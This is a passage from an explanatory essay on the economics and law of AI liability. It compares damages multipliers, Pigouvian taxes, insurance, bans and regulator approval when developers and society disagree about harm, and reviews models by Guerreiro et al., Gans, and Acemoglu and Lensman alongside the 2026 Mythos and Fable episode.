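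If courts make the company pay $7 for every $3 of ordinary harm its AI causes, its expected payment rises to $7 million, the full expected harm, and it leaves these trips to human drivers. Chen and Hua find that raising liability above the actual harm can correct excessive autonomy in this way and make society better off, even if it reduces research spending. Research might fall partly because a company that uses AI for fewer trips gains less by improving it.

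Higher damages can also lead the company to do the right amount of research, provided the research makes the AI safer in general. Suppose a research project would cut both kinds of risk by 10%. It would save society $700,000 if the AI took over the million trips. It would save the carmaker the same amount, because its $7 million bill for ordinary crashes would also fall by 10%. Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, says this result depends on "balanced" research. Hua adds that the best level of liability for the AI differs from the best level for the human user, even when their mistakes do the same damage.

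The method fails when research targets the extreme risk alone. Suppose a $1 million project would halve the chance of the extreme event but do nothing about ordinary crashes. Society would save $2 million, but the carmaker would save nothing because its payments depend only on ordinary crashes. Raising those payments further wouldn't change this. Chen and Hua find that liability can't achieve full efficiency in this case, and that rules limiting the extreme risk directly can do better.

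This weakness matters for advanced AI because some of the most important precautions, such as preventing a model from helping to build a biological weapon, may have little effect on everyday mistakes. Weil's version could reward such precautions. If targeted research halved the chance of the disaster, the right damages after each warning accident would also halve, from $10 billion to $5 billion. But the developer would benefit only if it could convince a court that the disaster had become less likely.

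## When developers expect less harm than society does

The remedies in the previous section are meant to make a developer pay more for the disasters it might cause. But a developer decides what to release before any disaster happens, so its choice depends on how much it expects to pay. Even if a company could pay for any amount of damage and courts always made it pay, it would still release a dangerous system if it believed the system was safe.

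Guerreiro and colleagues address this problem in a May 2026 paper. They point out that even pioneers of AI disagree about its risks. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google to speak openly about AI's threat to humanity, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have dismissed such concerns as overblown. All three have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, so ignorance of the technology can't explain their disagreement.

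### One algorithm, two estimates

In the 2026 model, each user's licence does harm of φ² to each of N households. The developer's own exposure, χ (chi), is 1 if it suffers as much as a household and 0 if it suffers no harm. If the user's benefit is u, society gains u − (N + χ)φ² from each user. Under full liability, the developer collects u, pays Nφ² for the households' losses and bears its own loss of χφ².

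Proposition 3 in the paper is the counterpart of the January 2024 result. If the developer and society have the same beliefs about φ², full payment after the harm makes their gains equal, and the developer tests and releases exactly when it should. If they disagree, the developer's expected gain per user exceeds society's by

(N + χ) × [Eˢ(φ²) − Eᵈ(φ²)]

where Eˢ(φ²) is the harm society expects and Eᵈ(φ²) is the harm the developer expects.

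This example uses the algorithm from the section on developers' assets, with 99 households, one developer who suffers as they do, and u = 100. The algorithm is either harmless or very harmful, and φ² is 20 if it is harmful. Society puts the chance that it is harmful at 10%, so it expects a φ² of 2. The developer puts the chance at 2.5%, so it expects a φ² of 0.5.

| Per user, if the developer releases immediately | As society expects | As the developer expects |
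|---|---|---|
| Licence revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Liability payment to households | −198 | −49.5 |
| Harm to the developer itself | −2 | −0.5 |
| **Gain** | −100 | 50 |

The developer releases the algorithm because it expects to gain 50 after paying all damages, although society expects to lose 100. These figures differ by 150 because the developer expects 1.5 less harm than society does for each of the 100 people at risk.

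Mild optimism does limited damage. The developer would have held this algorithm back if it had expected a φ² above 1, so it could have underestimated the harm by almost half and still made the right decision. It would have to underestimate the harm tenfold to release an algorithm with an expected φ² of 10. But a developer that expects no harm at all will release anything, so full liability has no effect on its decision.

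Larger awards can't reliably correct this. Quadrupling the damages would stop the developer in the example, because it would then expect to pay 198. But it would also stop a developer whose algorithm really had an expected φ² of 0.5, and society would lose a gain of 50. To choose the right multiple, a court would have to know how optimistic each developer was when it released its system. No multiple would deter a developer that expected no harm.

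The developer's optimism matters less when the people at risk are its own customers. In the model, customers pay less for an algorithm they expect to harm them, so the developer loses revenue however small it thinks the risk is. This protection disappears if customers ignore the harm, as they might with a system that manipulates them.

### Taxing the harm that the regulator expects

A government could instead charge the developer before release, using its own estimate of the harm. In the example, it would charge 198 per user. The developer would then expect to lose 98.5 and would not release the algorithm, however safe it thought the algorithm was.

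The government would have to add 1.5 to match society's loss of 100 exactly, because the developer also underestimates the harm to itself. This correction would rarely change a decision in a country with millions of households. Testing causes more difficulty, because an optimistic developer tests on too many people. In the 2026 model, a larger test group is more likely to reveal how harmful the algorithm is, but it also exposes more people to any harm. The optimistic developer thinks its algorithm will probably pass, so it values the test more highly than society does.

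Suppose a successful test would show for certain whether the algorithm is harmful. Society would expect sales after the test to bring a gain of 90 per household, since the algorithm has a 90% chance of passing. The developer would expect a gain of 97.5. How much this difference affects the size of the test depends on how quickly information grows with the number of testers. If doubling the information requires four times as many testers, the developer would choose about 17% too many.

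Guerreiro and colleagues show that a more complicated tax could correct the size of the test as well (Proposition 4). But the tax would be higher for more optimistic developers, so the government would need to know what each developer privately believes. If the government asked, an optimistic developer would claim to be as worried as the regulator in order to pay less.

A regulator that doesn't know developers' beliefs has to tax them all at the same rate (Proposition 5). It can still get the final release decision right by taking all the revenue from a system it considers harmful and none from one it considers beneficial, though a 100% tax is hard to distinguish from a ban. But in the first period, a single rate leads some developers to test on too many people and others on too few.

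According to the paper's abstract, Pigouvian taxes "fail to achieve the first-best outcome", whether they are paid after harm occurs or charged on expected harm. The failure can be much worse under full liability, because an optimistic developer may sell a harmful system to the whole population. If the developer instead pays a well-chosen tax in advance, it runs a test first, though one of the wrong size.

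### Testing followed by approval

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a policy that gives both decisions to the regulator (Proposition 6). In the example, the regulator allows immediate release to everyone if it expects φ² to be at most 1. Otherwise it limits the developer to a test group of the size it considers best. Everyone then sees the results, and the regulator approves or forbids full release based on its revised estimate.

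The regulator doesn't need to know how optimistic the developer is, because every developer in the model wants to go at least as far as the regulator allows. Similarly, if all drivers want to exceed a speed limit, enforcing it holds them to the same speed, however fast each would otherwise have gone. The policy also works when the developer can't pay for the harm, because it doesn't rely on the threat of damages.

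When a release can't be reversed, the regulator can only allow or forbid it, based on the evidence available beforehand. This would apply to an open-weight model, since its developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

The 2026 model assumes that the developer has already designed the algorithm. In the January 2024 model, the developer also chose how novel to make it, and could still choose the wrong level of novelty under an approval process. Testing and approval therefore prevent an optimistic developer from releasing a dangerous system, but may not prevent it from building the wrong one.

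### Claude Mythos

Guerreiro and colleagues cite the restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of a company limiting a release to learn about the risks to society. They write that many people thought this behaviour implausible when they first presented their paper.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a somewhat different reason. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, among them Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could repair their software before others had similar tools. Anthropic later said that wider access to such capabilities would have to wait for safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had.

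The Mythos release is good evidence that a developer may voluntarily hold a product back. It less closely resembles the beta test in the paper's model, which reveals how harmful an algorithm is but doesn't make it safer. Anthropic already knew that Mythos could be dangerous and used the delay to reduce the danger.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. By then the company considered its new safeguards, which pass risky requests to a weaker model, strong enough. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone.

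The government feared that hostile users could get around the safeguards, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release.

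This was a real disagreement between a developer and a government about the risk of one system, but it doesn't show which was right. The restrictions may have prevented serious attacks, or they may have deprived customers of a useful product for more than two weeks. The disagreement also differed from the model, in which both sides see the same test results. Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

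### If the regulator is wrong

Testing and approval achieve the best outcome in the model partly by definition, because Guerreiro and colleagues measure society's welfare using the regulator's beliefs, and the policy follows those same beliefs. In practice, the developer's estimate of the harm may be more accurate than the regulator's.

The next table shows what each decision would be worth to society, depending on who is right. It assumes that the first period counts for 30% of the total, that either a test or a full release reveals whether the algorithm is harmful, and that the developer withdraws it if so.

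| True chance that the algorithm is harmful | Society's gain from immediate release, per household | Society's gain from testing first, per household |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, as the developer believes | 83 | 68 |
| 10%, as the regulator believes | 33 | 63 |

Society loses 15 from a needless test and 30 from skipping a necessary one. The regulator should therefore require the test unless it thinks the developer is at least twice as likely as the regulator to be right. A quicker test would reduce both losses.

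A regulator can do more damage after a test that leaves some doubt. Suppose the results lower its estimate of the risk from 10% to 6%, and the developer draws the same lesson and lowers its own estimate from 2.5% to about 1.5%. The regulator refuses approval because the highest acceptable risk is 5%. Refusal saves society 20 per user if the regulator's estimate is right, but costs society about 70 per user if the developer's is right. The regulator would do better to approve if it thought there was even a one in four chance that the developer was right.

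The paper calls the beliefs of both sides in its model "dogmatic", meaning that the regulator and the developer update on test results but never on each other's opinions. This makes sense if the two have the same information and judge it differently, but less so if the developer is confident because it has spent months studying the system. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides disagree little and courts can enforce payment. Full liability then leaves the decision to the better-informed party.

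They also warn of regulatory capture, in which dominant companies shape policy to suit themselves. If the regulator adopted the developer's estimate of harm in return for political support, approval would protect against an optimistic developer no better than liability does.

### If the developer is the more worried side

The paper assumes that developers never expect more harm than society does. If a developer did, full liability could keep a useful system off the market. Suppose society expected a φ² of 0.8 and a gain of 20 from each user, while the developer expected a φ² of 1.2. Under full liability, the developer would expect to lose 20 per user, so it would withhold the system.

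Approval without liability works in this case. The developer would collect 100 per user and bear harm of only 1.2 itself, so it would still want to release the system, and the regulator could let it. If the law also imposed full liability, the developer would withhold the system even with approval. Approval also has no effect on a company that stays out of a market because it cares about the harm to other people.

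Competition makes it more plausible that developers expect less harm than society does. If several companies could build the same system, the one that expects the least harm is the most willing to release it. Full liability may strengthen this effect by leaving the market to companies that don't expect to pay damages. But a company's position can change quickly, as Anthropic's did in 2026. In April it restricted Mythos although no regulator had required it to, and in June it thought the government was too cautious about Fable.

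### How much people disagree

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, with LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

Most researchers are between these extremes. In a 2023 survey described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, the figure that Friedman cites, but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures. A regulator that used the mean would therefore estimate the risk to be about three times as high as a developer that used the median would. The audience at the Harvard event gave a mean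 of 50.5%, but they had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject and may have been unusually worried.

Experts also disagree about which dangers matter most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 of them on which three areas of risk concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks. A regulator and a developer could therefore agree that AI is dangerous and still want very different tests.

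Some disagreements come from different expectations about what AI will be able to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 2025 survey that asked experts whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. People can wait to see who was right about this, but nobody would want to settle a disagreement about a catastrophe by waiting to see whether it happens.

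The evidence that developers are more optimistic than the public is less direct. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. It found that 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 poll. Researchers who worked for companies were more likely than other researchers to say that the public worried too much.

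The same survey suggests that much of the gap is about benefits. Researchers and the public named the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the public did not believe that AI could improve people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. In the model, everyone agrees on the benefit and the dispute is only about harm. A real regulator might refuse approval because it doubted that a system was useful, even if it agreed with the developer about the danger.

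The comparison is rough, because the researchers came from 92 countries and most worked at universities. The surveys also don't measure the damages a particular company expects to pay, which determine how it responds to liability.

### Using an insurer's estimate

Compulsory insurance would replace the developer's estimate of harm with an insurer's. In the example, an insurer that shared society's estimate would charge a premium of 198 per user, and even the most optimistic developer would hold the algorithm back. If the insurer shared the developer's estimate, it would charge 49.5 and the developer would release the algorithm.

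An insurer has a financial reason to judge the risk accurately, which a regulator usually lacks. It loses money on claims if its estimate is too low and customers if it is too high. But the developer can choose the cheapest policy, which will tend to come from the most optimistic insurer. If ten insurers quoted premiums between 80 and 300 for the algorithm, the developer would pay 80 and release it. Insurers learn to correct for this by comparing their premiums with past claims, but they have no such record for AI disasters.

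A high premium doesn't necessarily mean the insurer expects a lot of harm. An insurer could share the developer's estimate of expected claims and still charge 198, four times that estimate, because the estimate is so uncertain. Guerreiro and colleagues cite insurers' recent attempts to exclude AI from company policies as a sign of uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. If the law made insurance compulsory and every insurer refused to sell it, the result would be an effective ban, even though no regulator had decided on one.

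The insurer's opinion also matters only for the harm its policy covers. Trout's $20 billion limit on commercial cover would exclude nearly all of the harm from a $1 trillion disaster.

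## Liability, taxes and bans compared when harm is uncertain

So far the decision has been whether to release one risky system, but governments often have to deal with both a technology that has already done damage and a newer rival that few people have used. If a government penalises the first, firms will switch to the second, which could prove just as harmful.

Gans models policy choice under uncertain harm in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*. He ranks liability first, followed by a Pigouvian tax, a ban on adoption, and a ban on research.

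### One technology known to be harmful, one unknown

Every sector in the model uses one of two technologies, A and B. Gans has in mind rivals such as petrol and electric cars, which competed at the start of the twentieth century, or different ways of building AI. Some sectors are better suited to A and others to B. Sectors are numbered from 0 to 1, and A is worth (1 − i)Q_A to sector i while B is worth iQ_B, where Q_A and Q_B are their qualities.

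Research raises quality in steps of Δ, with at most one step in each of two periods, so the highest possible quality is 2Δ. Each technology is either harmless or does harm of δ to outsiders, measured on the same scale as quality. If A is harmful, for instance, sector i does harm of (1 − i)δ by using it. Gans assumes that δ is between Δ and 2Δ, so a harmful technology does more good than harm only after two steps.

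People discover harm only through use. If half of all sectors use a technology for one period without any sign of harm, a 40% chance that it is harmful falls to 25%. If all sectors do, the chance falls to zero.

Now suppose that only A was ready in the first period, and that its use showed it to be harmful. Gans considers four policies for the second period:

- An adoption ban forbids anyone to use A.
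- A research ban forbids anyone to improve A, but leaves the existing version on sale.
- A Pigouvian tax charges the users of A for its full harm.
- Liability makes the users and suppliers of either technology pay for any harm it turns out to have done, up to the value they got from it.

In a worked example with 1,000 sectors, Δ is $1 million and δ is $1.5 million. Research succeeds on both technologies in the second period, so A reaches a quality of $2 million and B arrives with a quality of $1 million. The probability p that B is harmful is 0.4, so its expected harm is $0.6 million.

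After subtracting harm, A is worth 0.5 to society and B is worth 0.4, before adjusting for how well each suits the sector. Sector i should use A if (1 − i) × 0.5 is more than i × 0.4. The best share of sectors using A is therefore 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or 56%. The table compares this with the share under each policy. Under the two bans, A stays at its old quality because nobody improves it.

| Policy | Share of sectors using A | Society's expected gain, in millions of dollars |
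|---|---|---|
| Unlimited liability (the best outcome) | 56% | 339 |
| Limited liability | 45% | 334 |
| No regulation | 67% | 333 |
| Tax on A alone | 33% | 317 |
| Adoption ban on A | 0% | 200 |
| Research ban on A | 50% | −38 |

The tax leads too many sectors to use B. Users of A pay $1.5 million per unit, while users of B pay nothing because nobody has yet shown that B is harmful. Under liability, users of B also pay nothing at first, but sellers and users of B know that they may have to pay later. If liability is unlimited, they expect to pay 40% of $1.5 million, which equals the expected harm. Liability works better than the tax in this model because people take into account harm that nobody has discovered yet.

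Limited liability does slightly worse. B is worth only $1 million per unit, so its users and suppliers can't pay more than that, and they expect to pay $0.4 million instead of $0.6 million. This makes B look a little too attractive, though less so than the tax does.

The paper's summary of results gives a different formula for limited liability, which appears to contain a misprint. In the notation used here, that formula gives the share of sectors using A as (2Δ − δ)/(3Δ − δ + pΔ), or 26% in the example. But the sector on the boundary must do equally well with either technology, so (1 − I)(2Δ − δ) = I(Δ − pΔ), where I is the share using A. Solving for I gives (2Δ − δ)/(3Δ − δ − pΔ), with a minus sign before pΔ, or 45%. The plus sign would also make limited liability worse than the tax in this example, contradicting Gans's proof that liability always does at least as well (Proposition 8).

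Leaving firms unregulated does better than the tax on A because firms then ignore the harm from both technologies, and the two mistakes partly cancel out. The tax corrects only one of them. Gans finds that if the government can't tax B, the best tax on A is below A's full harm (Proposition 7). In the example, the best tax is $0.75 million, half of A's harm, and it would fall to zero if B had an even chance of being harmful.

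Having no regulation does much worse if research on A fails, because firms would still use A even though it would then do more harm than good. If each line of research had an even chance of success, society would expect to gain about $192 million with the tax and only $74 million without it.

### Why the bans do worse

Gans proves that a tax always does at least as well as an adoption ban (Proposition 5), and that a research ban does worse than either (Proposition 4). An adoption ban prevents harm from the old version of A, but it also stops firms from using an improved version whose benefits would exceed its harm. Scientists stop working on A because they couldn't sell the improved version. A research ban also stops their work on A, but it lets firms keep using the old version, which does more harm than good.

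A ban may prevent the research society most needs. In the example, improving A alone would bring society $250 million, while developing B alone would bring an expected $200 million. Society should therefore put more than half its scientists to work on A, even though A is the technology known to be harmful. Gans calls this "doubling down". With these values of Δ and δ, it is the right choice whenever B has more than a one-in-three chance of being harmful.

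In the model, a government should respond to a harmful technology by supporting its alternative, as intuition suggests, if the alternative is probably safe. When both are doubtful, it can be better to improve the familiar technology until its benefits exceed its harm. This argument assumes that research raises benefits without raising harm. In AI the two often rise together, since a model that is better at repairing software may also be better at attacking it. Gans notes that if harm rises in proportion to quality, improving a technology that does more harm than good can't make its benefits exceed its harm.

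An adoption ban may also be hard to keep. If someone improved A despite the ban, the government would want to lift the ban because the new version would be worth using. Scientists who expected this would keep working on A. Gans avoids this problem by assuming that governments keep their word.

### A tax on suspected harm

The tax does worse than liability partly because Gans assumes the government can tax only proven harm. He shows that without this restriction, a tax also achieves the best outcome (Proposition 3). The government would charge A's suppliers $1.5 million per unit and B's suppliers $0.6 million, and would give no refund if B later proved harmless. Firms would then choose A in 56% of sectors, the same share as under unlimited liability.

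The tax would also lead scientists to work on the right technology, if the chance that research succeeds follows the particular formula Gans assumes. Under other formulas, too many scientists may work on whichever technology is ahead, because each ignores how much joining lowers the others' chances of success. This would happen even if both technologies were harmless, so charging for harm doesn't correct it.

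Gans rules out the wider tax because he thinks taxing a technology that nobody has used would be practically or politically difficult. This is plausible, but governments do regulate AI applications before they cause harm, as the European Union does with its risk tiers. If a government can tax suspected harm, liability loses its advantage in the model.

The remaining question is whether the government or the suppliers and users of B can better estimate the chance of harm. If the government wrongly believed that B had a 60% chance of being harmful, it would tax B at $0.9 million and drive 83% of sectors to A. Society would gain $304 million, less than if the government had taxed only A. Liability avoids this mistake because the government doesn't need to estimate anything, but the suppliers and users of B must estimate the chance of harm themselves.

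In Gans's model, developers all share society's estimate of the chance of harm. If they put the chance of harm from B at 10% instead of 40%, unlimited liability would lead only 37% of sectors to use A, for a gain of $323 million. If they were certain B was safe, the result would be the same as with the tax on A alone. The kind of optimism Guerreiro and colleagues study therefore reduces liability's advantage over this tax in the example but doesn't reverse it, because everyone agrees about the harm from A.

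### When no improvement would make the technology worthwhile

Gans's ranking depends on harm being moderate. If δ is less than Δ, even a harmful technology is worth using after one step, so there is no case for a ban. If δ is more than 2Δ, no version of a harmful technology is ever worth using. Gans says this strengthens the case for a ban, because it no longer prevents any useful improvement.

Suppose the harm in the example is $4 million instead of $1.5 million. Society should then abandon A even at its highest quality. A ban, a $4 million tax and unlimited liability would all stop firms from using A, so they are equally good here, though a ban may be easier to enforce.

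B is the bigger problem because it has a 40% chance of doing $4 million of harm, so its expected harm is $1.6 million, more than the $1 million it is worth. Under limited liability, its users and suppliers expect to pay only $0.4 million, so they go ahead. A tax or ban that requires proof of harm doesn't stop them either. Unless the government could make liability unlimited, it would have to tax B's expected harm or ban B as a precaution.

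The case for a precautionary ban is weaker when harm is moderate. If the harm is again $1.5 million and A has proved safe, banning B would give society $1 billion once A reaches a quality of $2 million and B a quality of $1 million. Doing nothing would also give $1 billion, because the sectors best suited to B would gain about as much as society lost from its overuse elsewhere. Unlimited liability would give $1.033 billion, with 17% of sectors still using B.

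### If use reveals the harm

A ban on an unproven technology has another drawback if people learn about harm only by using the technology, because nobody will find out whether the ban was necessary. Gans examines this problem in his earlier paper on learning about harms, which he wrote partly in response to calls for a pause in AI development.

The paper describes one technology over two periods. Full use of the technology brings a benefit of b per period, and does harm of d if it turns out to be harmful, where d is greater than b. The probability of harm is again p. The more people use the technology in the first period, the more likely society is to discover any harm before the second.

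Take the case where society can stop using the technology once it finds harm. Full use in the first period brings an expected b − pd and reveals the truth. With probability 1 − p the technology is safe, and society goes on to gain b in the second period, which counts for w times as much as the first. Full use is therefore worthwhile if

b − pd + w(1 − p)b ≥ 0, or p ≤ (1 + w)b/(d + wb).

The January 2024 draft gives the denominator as d − wb, which doesn't follow from its own expression for the expected gain. With b = 1, d = 3 and w = 0.9, the correct threshold is 49%, but the printed formula gives 90%. At a 60% risk, full use would lose an expected 0.8 in the first period and gain an expected 0.36 in the second, so society should not adopt the technology.

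The correction doesn't affect Gans's main conclusion. If society couldn't learn from using the technology, it should adopt it only if the risk p were below b/d, or 33%. Because it can learn, it should accept a risk of up to 49%. At a risk of 40%, for example, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, but what it learns makes the second period worth 0.54.

Researchers can also find the harm before anyone adopts the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". The next table shows the best share of first-period use in four situations, with the same values of b, d and w. It assumes that a laboratory would detect real harm half the time.

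| Chance of harm | Nobody can learn | Use reveals harm, and society can stop | Use reveals harm, but society can't stop | Laboratory reveals harm, but society can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When society can't stop using a technology it has adopted, learning through use makes optimists more cautious and some pessimists less so. At a 30% risk of harm, society would adopt the technology everywhere if it had nothing to learn. It should instead start with 59% of cases, so that it isn't committed everywhere if harm appears. At a 35% risk, it would avoid the technology if it had nothing to learn, but it should try it in 46% of cases to find out more.

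If the technology can be tested in a laboratory, society has no reason to use it as an experiment. If society can't reverse its decision, it should wait for the laboratory results. If it can reverse the decision, laboratory work has no effect on the first period, and society should adopt the technology at once only if the risk is below 33%.

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for a general audience, Gans recommends small-scale experiments while damage can still be limited, instead of a pause. This fits the middle of the table, where a partial release gives some information with less risk of harm.

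Laboratory tests can replace public use as a way to discover some types of harm, but not others. Gans thinks they work best when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as medicines and building materials largely do. They are less reliable when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, generative AI might discourage students by making cheating easier, but over several years it might also give them better ways to learn. By contrast, Anthropic didn't need to release Claude Mythos to the public to discover that it could find serious flaws in software.

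Someone also has to pay to investigate whether a product is harmful. In *Regulation and Responsible Innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2025) ask whether firms should look for harm early, using money they would otherwise spend on innovation, or leave the work to regulators, who usually examine products after release. They find that regulators should sometimes bear the full burden of investigating.

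### If time reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a much more cautious conclusion than Gans because they assume society learns by waiting. In their model, a new technology makes output grow faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have already adopted the technology will be unable to switch back and will keep doing damage. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, no matter how few people use the technology.

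Their numerical example assumes a 20% initial chance that a disaster is coming, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. The chance that one is still coming therefore falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40.

A sector should adopt the new technology when its immediate gain exceeds the expected cost of being unable to switch back:

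Q_N − Q_O > pλη × [Q_O/(r − g_O) + (k − 1)Q_N/(r − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. The chance that a disaster is coming is p, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The interest rate is r, and k is the yearly damage after a disaster as a multiple of the sector's output. The expression in brackets is the total loss to society if the sector can't switch back.

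Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of all sectors would get stuck and that k ranges from 1 to 5. Output grows at 2% a year with the old technology. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if output grows at 2.6% with it, and almost 60 years if output grows at 3.8%.

In this model, society should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly. The damage grows along with the technology's abilities, so faster growth makes a permanent disaster much worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters relatively little. In sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies earlier adoption.

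These dates depend heavily on guesses about the risk, and partly on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old. The more important assumption is that nobody learns from using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they accept that early use might teach society something and leave such experiments to later research. If a harm could be discovered only through use, society would learn nothing about it by going 40 years without the technology.

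Private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax can correct this, but the right rate differs between sectors and changes every year. For example, if a disaster in a sector would do yearly damage of four times output, and the firm would bear half of that damage, the best tax with growth of 2.6% starts at about 71% of the sector's output. It falls to 30% after 20 years and 12% after 40.

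A single tax rate for all sectors delays adoption but can't change which sector adopts first. This matters if the most dangerous uses are also the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for the platforms. In such cases they recommend a "regulatory sandbox" that bans the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough and allows it elsewhere. This gives up less of the technology's benefits than a permanent ban would. Adding a uniform tax to the sandbox works better still.

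### What liability can do when adoption is permanent

In this model, full liability would make the tax and the ban unnecessary if firms shared society's view of the risk and were able to pay for all the damage. A firm that expected to pay for all the damage would wait until the date that is best for society. Firms in sectors where the damage would be greater would wait longer, without a regulator having to set a timetable.

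Permanent damage is especially hard to pay for. If a sector can't switch back and does yearly damage of five times its output, it owes five times everything it will ever produce. The next table applies the condition above to sectors with different levels of damage, with growth of 2.6%. In the third column, the firm can lose at most all its future output.

| Yearly damage, as a multiple of output | Adoption with full liability (the best date) | Adoption with liability capped at output | Adoption with no liability |
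|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 18 | Year 18 | Immediately |
| 3 | Year 35 | Year 18 | Immediately |
| 5 | Year 43 | Year 18 | Immediately |

Capped liability still delays adoption by 18 years, because firms don't want to lose their income. But it treats all three sectors alike, so the most dangerous one adopts 25 years too early. A regulator who could tell these sectors apart would do better with the sandbox.

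Acemoglu and Lensman add in a footnote that a charge after the disaster would work in much the same way as their tax, but "may not be credible". By then, every sector that can switch back has done so, and the others cannot. Collecting the charge would not reduce the damage, so a government might decide not to collect it. If firms expect this, the threat of a charge won't make them wait.

A threat to make firms pay may be more credible from courts than from a tax authority, because victims still want compensation when it is too late to prevent the harm. But a legislature can intervene, as Congress did when it limited small-aircraft makers' liability for older planes. Legislators would be more tempted to protect firms that ran services the country could no longer do without.

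Where firms can switch back, liability is still useful after the harm appears. In the example with b = 1 and d = 3, a liable firm that carried on would gain 1 and pay 3, so it stops at once. If it can't stop, liability only moves the cost from the victims to the firm. The compensation still helps the victims, but liability can then prevent harm only by influencing the firm's decision to adopt in the first place.

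Liability may also make firms wait too long if using a technology reveals whether it is harmful. At a 40% risk in Gans's example, early users expect to lose 0.2, but the information they produce helps everyone. A monopolist might accept the early loss because it would collect the later benefit, while competing firms would each prefer to let another go first. Gans notes the same problem between countries, which tend to experiment too little because they can learn from one another's experience. A government could correct this by subsidising a limited trial, since the information is another benefit that the developer doesn't capture.

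Governments can also prepare for harm in advance. Gans suggests, for example, archiving historical records with unalterable time stamps so that people could detect later AI forgeries. If such preparation cut the harm in his example from 3 to 2, and society could still reverse its decision, the highest acceptable risk would rise from 49% to 66%.

None of these models ranks the four policies when adoption is permanent and the harm can be discovered only through use. In Gans's comparison of liability, taxes and bans, firms can change technology freely in every period. He acknowledges that real technologies often become entrenched, citing light-water nuclear reactors. Private companies invested in this design because it had been chosen for American submarines, and other designs fell behind. His ranking is therefore better evidence about AI services that customers can cancel than about open-weight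 models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

### Liability after a head start

A developer can sometimes reduce permanent harm by controlling who gets a technology first. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, studies a bank and an attacker who both use AI to search for flaws in the bank's software. The attacker needs to find only one flaw, so the bank must repair every flaw it can. If the bank gets the AI first, it has time to make repairs before an attack can begin, and liability for a breach gives it a reason to make them.

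Full liability isn't always best here, even when the bank has a head start. If the attacker expects the bank to repair its software quickly, he hurries to find a flaw before it is fixed. The bank may then spend more on extra defence than society saves in avoided harm. The optimal level of liability never falls as the head start gets longer, because the bank can do more of its work before the attacker has access. In the main case Gans considers, full liability is optimal if the head start is long enough.

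But a long head start keeps the AI from everyone else who could benefit from it. Gans finds that a shorter head start with partial liability can be better if those people lose a lot by waiting.

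## Proving harm and collecting damages

A victim has to get through six steps in court before the developer pays anything, whereas in the economic models the developer pays for harm automatically.

1. **Harm.** The victim has suffered a loss that the law compensates, such as an injury or damage to property.
2. **Duty.** The developer had a legal duty to protect this victim from this kind of harm.
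3. **Carelessness or defect.** The developer took too little care or, under product liability law, sold a defective product.
4. **Causation.** The carelessness or defect caused the loss.
5. **Defences.** The developer has no defence that defeats the claim, such as a right to free speech.
6. **Judgment and collection.** A court orders payment or the parties settle, and the developer has the money.

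A claim with an 80% chance of success at each of the six steps has only a 26% chance of passing them all. Strict liability for dangerous activities removes the third step, but this raises the chance only to 33%. Real claims don't have such uniform odds, and most settle before judgment, but a victim with a good case at every step can still easily end up with nothing.

The table shows where three kinds of claim are likely to run into trouble.

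| Step | A chatbot harms its user | A criminal uses a model to harm a stranger | Many small falsehoods mislead the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Clear | Clear | Often not a loss the law recognises |
| Duty | Likely | Disputed | Doubtful, unless the falsehood names someone |
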